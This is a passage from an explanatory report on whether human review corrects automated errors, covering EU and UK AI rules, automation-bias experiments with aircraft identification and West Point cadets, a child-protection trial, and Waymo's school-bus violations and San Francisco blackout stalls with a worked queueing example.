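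Some of the guidance is more specific, such as a guide from UK audit offices that recommends running the same prompt several times. This is worthwhile because two identical runs in Yorke's experiment differed on 2.8% of labels on average. But the guidance documents do not consistently call for organizations to report how many outputs reach a reviewer, or which cases they excluded when calculating accuracy.

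The UK documents mostly address the body that uses a system, while EU law places heavy duties on the supplier. EU law may also treat a public body as the supplier if it builds a classifier on a purchased model and puts it into service under its own name. Under EU law, suppliers assess their own compliance for many high-risk uses. They must state the system's accuracy in its instructions, whereas the UK's transparency template lets public bodies leave the model specification blank for some off-the-shelf models. Users of high-risk systems in the EU must suspend them if certain risks arise, but each member state decides how far its own public authorities can be fined.

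Most of these EU duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated July 8, amended the Act, and the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that it took effect on July 27 and postponed the high-risk duties. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives the new dates:

- **December 2, 2027**, for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include remote biometric identification and assessing eligibility for public benefits.
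- **August 2, 2028**, for high-risk AI built into regulated products.

The election chatbot would probably not count as high-risk, because the list covers systems meant to influence votes, not ones that explain how to vote. The Act does not apply to systems used only for military purposes.

One reason for the delay was that technical standards were not ready. Suppliers that follow an official EU standard are presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still developing the others.

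## Whether human review corrects misreadings

UK and EU rules both call for people to review high-stakes cases. The strong form of the argument for review is that a machine does not need to read context if a person does. A gun detector would only have to flag shapes that look like guns, because someone who knows about a school play would cancel the alarm. If this works, untested conditions matter much less, since a person can learn about a new deadline or a converted barracks without anyone retraining a model.

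For it to work, the reviewer must:

- have the facts that the machine lacks
- have time to use them
- be willing to disagree with the machine
- be able to stop the action

Review can fail if any one of these four conditions is missing. The company staff who checked the clarinet alert had the same kind of image as the software, and at Kenwood the reviewers were right but the principal missed their cancellation. If each condition held 90% of the time, independently of the others, all four would hold in 66% of cases (0.9⁴), and about a third of the machine's errors would get through.

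Reviewers also add errors of their own. Let e be the machine's error rate, c the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and h the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overturns. Then

error rate after review = e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × h

If reviewers correct 66% of wrong outputs but make 2% of correct ones wrong, review cuts an error rate of 5% to 3.6% but raises an error rate of 1% to 2.3%. Even in the second case, review may be worthwhile if the errors it removes are much worse than the ones it adds. An agency can measure how often reviewers do each by slipping outputs it knows to be wrong or correct into their queue.

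### Nine thousand people identifying aircraft

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on whether people disagree with a machine in a military task. In it, 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, had to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. Participants practised on five pictures and learned after each one whether they were right. They then did ten timed rounds with some or all of the aircraft's distinguishing features hidden.

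After each answer, participants usually received advice from a "team member", either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answers. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right, and varied whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. How often they did so after advice from the AI depended on how much they knew about AI and had used it:

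| Background in AI | Estimated chance of changing the answer |
|---|---|
| Lowest | 20% |
| Middling (the peak) | 25% |
| Highest | 16% |

Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people rely on AI too much, while more knowledge corrects this. But some of the advice was right, so changing an answer was not always a mistake. A more direct measure is the share of changes that led to the right answer. Among people who had done badly during practice, that share rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased.

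Participants got an average of 2.65 of the five practice pictures right, or 53%, when guessing would have given 50%. Many therefore had little basis for disagreeing with anyone. The experiment represents a school principal looking at a phone better than it represents a trained image analyst.

### Cadets at West Point

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier experiment who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The comparison covers AI advice in the five easier rounds, where participants could check the answer against a guide.

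| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Practice pictures identified correctly | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, share of all rounds compared | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, estimated share of rounds where it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Rejected correct AI advice, share of all rounds compared | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets were also more likely to change their answers when the adviser was supposedly well tested (8.5% of rounds, against 4.6% for an adviser still in testing). This made almost no difference among the civilians. Paying attention to testing is sensible, but it could mislead an officer who uses well-tested software in conditions it was not tested for.

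The last row of the table is probably misleading in suggesting that people waste a great deal of good advice. The paper describes the analysis as covering advice that contradicted a person's first answer, but it seems to include rounds in which the advice agreed with the cadet. If 236 cadets did five easy rounds each, with AI advice in four rounds out of nine, there would be about 524 easy rounds with AI advice, and the analysis includes 516. If so, a cadet who was right from the start and kept the answer would count as having rejected correct advice.

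The cadets' lower rate of following wrong advice is more believable, but its cause is unclear. Kahn and colleagues think military education and training with AI may explain it. The gap remained after they adjusted for practice scores and background in AI, neither of which predicted who would follow wrong advice. The civilians took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when far more people had used chatbots. The cadets were also students answering a 12-minute survey for a little course credit, not officers choosing targets.

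Neither experiment measured what people do when a system gives no alert. Kahn and colleagues also cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with software that was always highly accurate than with software whose accuracy varied. A long record of accuracy may therefore make reviewers less likely to notice when conditions change.

In real operations, people have died both because operators relied too heavily on automated systems and because they rejected correct output. In 2003, the automated identification systems of Patriot missile batteries contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn partly blame an established practice of leaving the automatic settings on. In 1988, the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified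 the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress.

### When people and software do better together

The best evidence in favor of review comes from child protection. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes a randomized trial, with a sample of 4,681, in which an algorithm supported some decisions in real time about which reports of possible abuse to investigate. Access to the algorithm cut children's hospital admissions for injury by 21% and reduced the child protection agency's surveillance of Black children.

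The trial compared caseworkers who had the algorithm with caseworkers who did not. It is stronger evidence than a survey experiment because the caseworkers made real decisions and the researchers measured what happened to the children afterwards. Grimon and Mills also calculated that workers and algorithm together would be more efficient and fairer than full automation. The trial did not let the algorithm decide alone, so that result depends on their model of what an automated system would have done.

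Notes from the workers' discussions suggest that the combination worked because the algorithm shifted their attention to information that complemented its own. If an algorithm scores a family's official records, for example, workers who see the score can spend their time on what the caller said, which the records do not contain. They then meet the first condition for useful review, since they have facts the machine lacks. Discussing each case also gives them some time and an opportunity to disagree.

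Few of the systems described so far work like this. Witnesses who check a face match and staff who check a gun alert mostly repeat the software's task, so they are likely to make errors on the same hard cases.

### The school bus in Austin

Driverless taxis use human review differently, because the car's software triggers requests for help. Waymo's remote staff answer specific questions but do not drive the cars or watch them continuously. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the software can use or reject their advice.

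On the morning of January 12, 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up pupils, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. Texas law requires drivers to wait. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructs what followed from video:

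1. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped, before any other vehicle did.
2. Three other vehicles passed the bus.
3. The car sent its remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. A fourth vehicle passed the bus.
5. A remote worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
6. The car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind it followed.

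The car did not crash, but it had been doing the right thing until a worker gave it the wrong answer. The worker could have kept it where it was by answering "Yes". When the NTSB published this account in March, it had not explained why the worker answered wrongly, and the remedy depends on the reason. Better equipment would help if the picture was blurred or delayed, while more staff would help if the worker was hurrying through a queue.

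Seven driverless vehicle companies told a US senator that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) points out that the Austin case casts doubt on this claim. A car that asks for help when its software is unsure has little basis for overruling the reply.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the software put the chance of active signals at 90%, and that remote workers answer such questions correctly 98% of the time. A "No" would reduce the odds of active signals from 9 to 1 to

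9 × (0.02 / 0.98) = 0.18

That is a probability of about 16%. The worker is probably right, but waiting a minute does little harm and passing a loading bus can kill a child, so the car should still wait or ask someone else. Treating the reply as one more piece of evidence, rather than the final word, would have allowed for this risk.

### Violations before and after the recall

The January case followed months of similar violations with a different cause. In August 2025 Waymo released software with a new method for predicting what other road users would do. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a filing with the US road safety regulator, cars with this software sometimes stopped for a school bus, calculated that they might be blocking it, and drove on to get out of its way. Human review could not have corrected this unless the cars had sent a request for it,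 and there would have been no reason for a request if the software had assigned high confidence to its mistaken decision.

Waymo installed a fix between November 5 and 17 and formally recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles in December. It believed the fix made its cars better than human drivers around school buses (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). Austin's school district said five more violations occurred in November after Waymo said it had updated the software. The district had counted at least 19 since the start of the school year. It asked Waymo to stop operating near schools at pick-up and drop-off times, and Waymo refused (Shepardson, *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*, 2026).

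Philip Koopman, a safety engineer and professor emeritus at Carnegie Mellon University, made a back-of-the-envelope estimate that Waymo's cars broke school-bus rules perhaps ten times as often as human drivers (Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*). Checking this estimate, or Waymo's opposite claim, would require knowing how many stopped buses the cars had met. Koopman also argued that if the behavior was new that fall, miles driven with earlier software had not predicted it. According to Waymo's recall filing, the behavior appeared only with the August release, which supports his argument.

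In November 2026 the regulator opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked. Most of the violations it is examining came after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Some may have the same cause as before, and others, like the one on January 12, may involve a remote worker's mistake that the fix did not address. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*, 2026). That is encouraging, but citations depend on someone recording the violation. Austin's buses have cameras for this purpose, while Koopman notes that the reports from Atlanta relied on people who happened to be watching.

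### The San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, as human drivers should, but they sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars drove through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). The software could therefore handle dark signals most of the time.

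In a filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) says that its cars had no notable problems for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., the cars' requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level and replies slowed down. Some cars waited at dark intersections for replies, which added to the congestion. The company suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The figure of more than 1,500 stalled cars in several reports is a count of these stops, and is nearly twice the number of cars that were there. Not every stop involved a dark signal. In over 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself, and in the rest workers had to retrieve it.

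The consequences for the city were still serious. The county's transportation authority reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation (SFCTA, 2026). Waymo's phone line for emergency services was also overloaded. City dispatchers called it 31 times (KTVU, *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*), and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold (KQED, *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*, 2026).

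Standing still would have been the safe choice in Austin, where one car faced one bus, but in San Francisco it added to the congestion because many cars did it at once. A safe state for one car may not be safe for hundreds of cars together. Some of the stalled cars also blocked other Waymo cars. Remote help may struggle with this if it treats each car as independent, according to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a center for law and technology.

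### Why the requests arrive together

Such a system can fail quickly. Suppose a company runs 1,000 cars and employs 20 remote workers, who each need a minute to answer a request.

| | Ordinary day | Blackout |
|---|---|---|
| How often each car asks | Once in 100 hours | Every 5 minutes |
| Requests per hour | 10 | 12,000 |
| Requests the staff can answer per hour | 1,200 | 1,200 |

On an ordinary day the company appears to have 120 times the staff it needs, but in the blackout it has only a tenth of what it needs. To keep up, each worker would have to answer in six seconds, less than the seven or ten seconds participants in the aircraft experiments had to identify a picture. Hurrying would shorten the queue but lead to more answers like the one in Austin.

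If the workers keep taking a minute per request, the queue eventually stops growing, because a waiting car sends no new requests. Twenty workers answer 20 cars a minute, so they need 50 minutes to answer all 1,000. Each car therefore drives for 5 minutes and waits for about 45, so around 900 of the 1,000 cars are standing still at any moment.

The hypothetical company has one worker for every 50 cars. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 workers on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Nobody outside the companies can repeat the calculation with real figures, because all seven refused to tell Senator Edward J. Markey's office how often their vehicles send requests for help.

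A small staff can serve a large fleet only because cars normally need help at different times. A distribution shift makes many cars uncertain at once, for the same reason. It may also make help scarcer. During the blackout, Waymo's facilities lost power, and the city's dispatchers and firefighters were busy with the emergency that had caused the requests.

The same thing can happen wherever a system passes its uncertain cases to people. The election chatbot with 200 approved answers sent clerks 575 of its 10,000 daily questions. If a court changed the voter ID rule the day before the election, and the chatbot passed on questions about it from 4,000 voters on election day, the clerks would receive about eight times as many questions as usual when they have the least time to answer them.

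Smart Cities Dive (2025) reports that Koopman called the failure in San Francisco "entirely foreseeable" and that other experts want regulators to make companies take part in simulated emergencies before a real one happens. Each car's behavior was reasonable on its own, so testers would have to simulate the whole fleet together with its staff to reveal the problem. A 2024 California law gives companies until July 1, 2026, to let emergency crews reach a person by phone within 30 seconds.

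Waymo mainly fixed the problem by giving its cars the missing context. The company can now mark a whole region as blacked out, so cars there need to request human review less often. An alert also warns the company when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. One person's judgment about the region can then replace thousands of separate answers, but a mistake in marking the region would affect every car in it.

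An election office could do the same by approving one new answer about voter ID, but a commander with 1,000 proposed targets would need a separate check of each building, however quickly the software produced the list.
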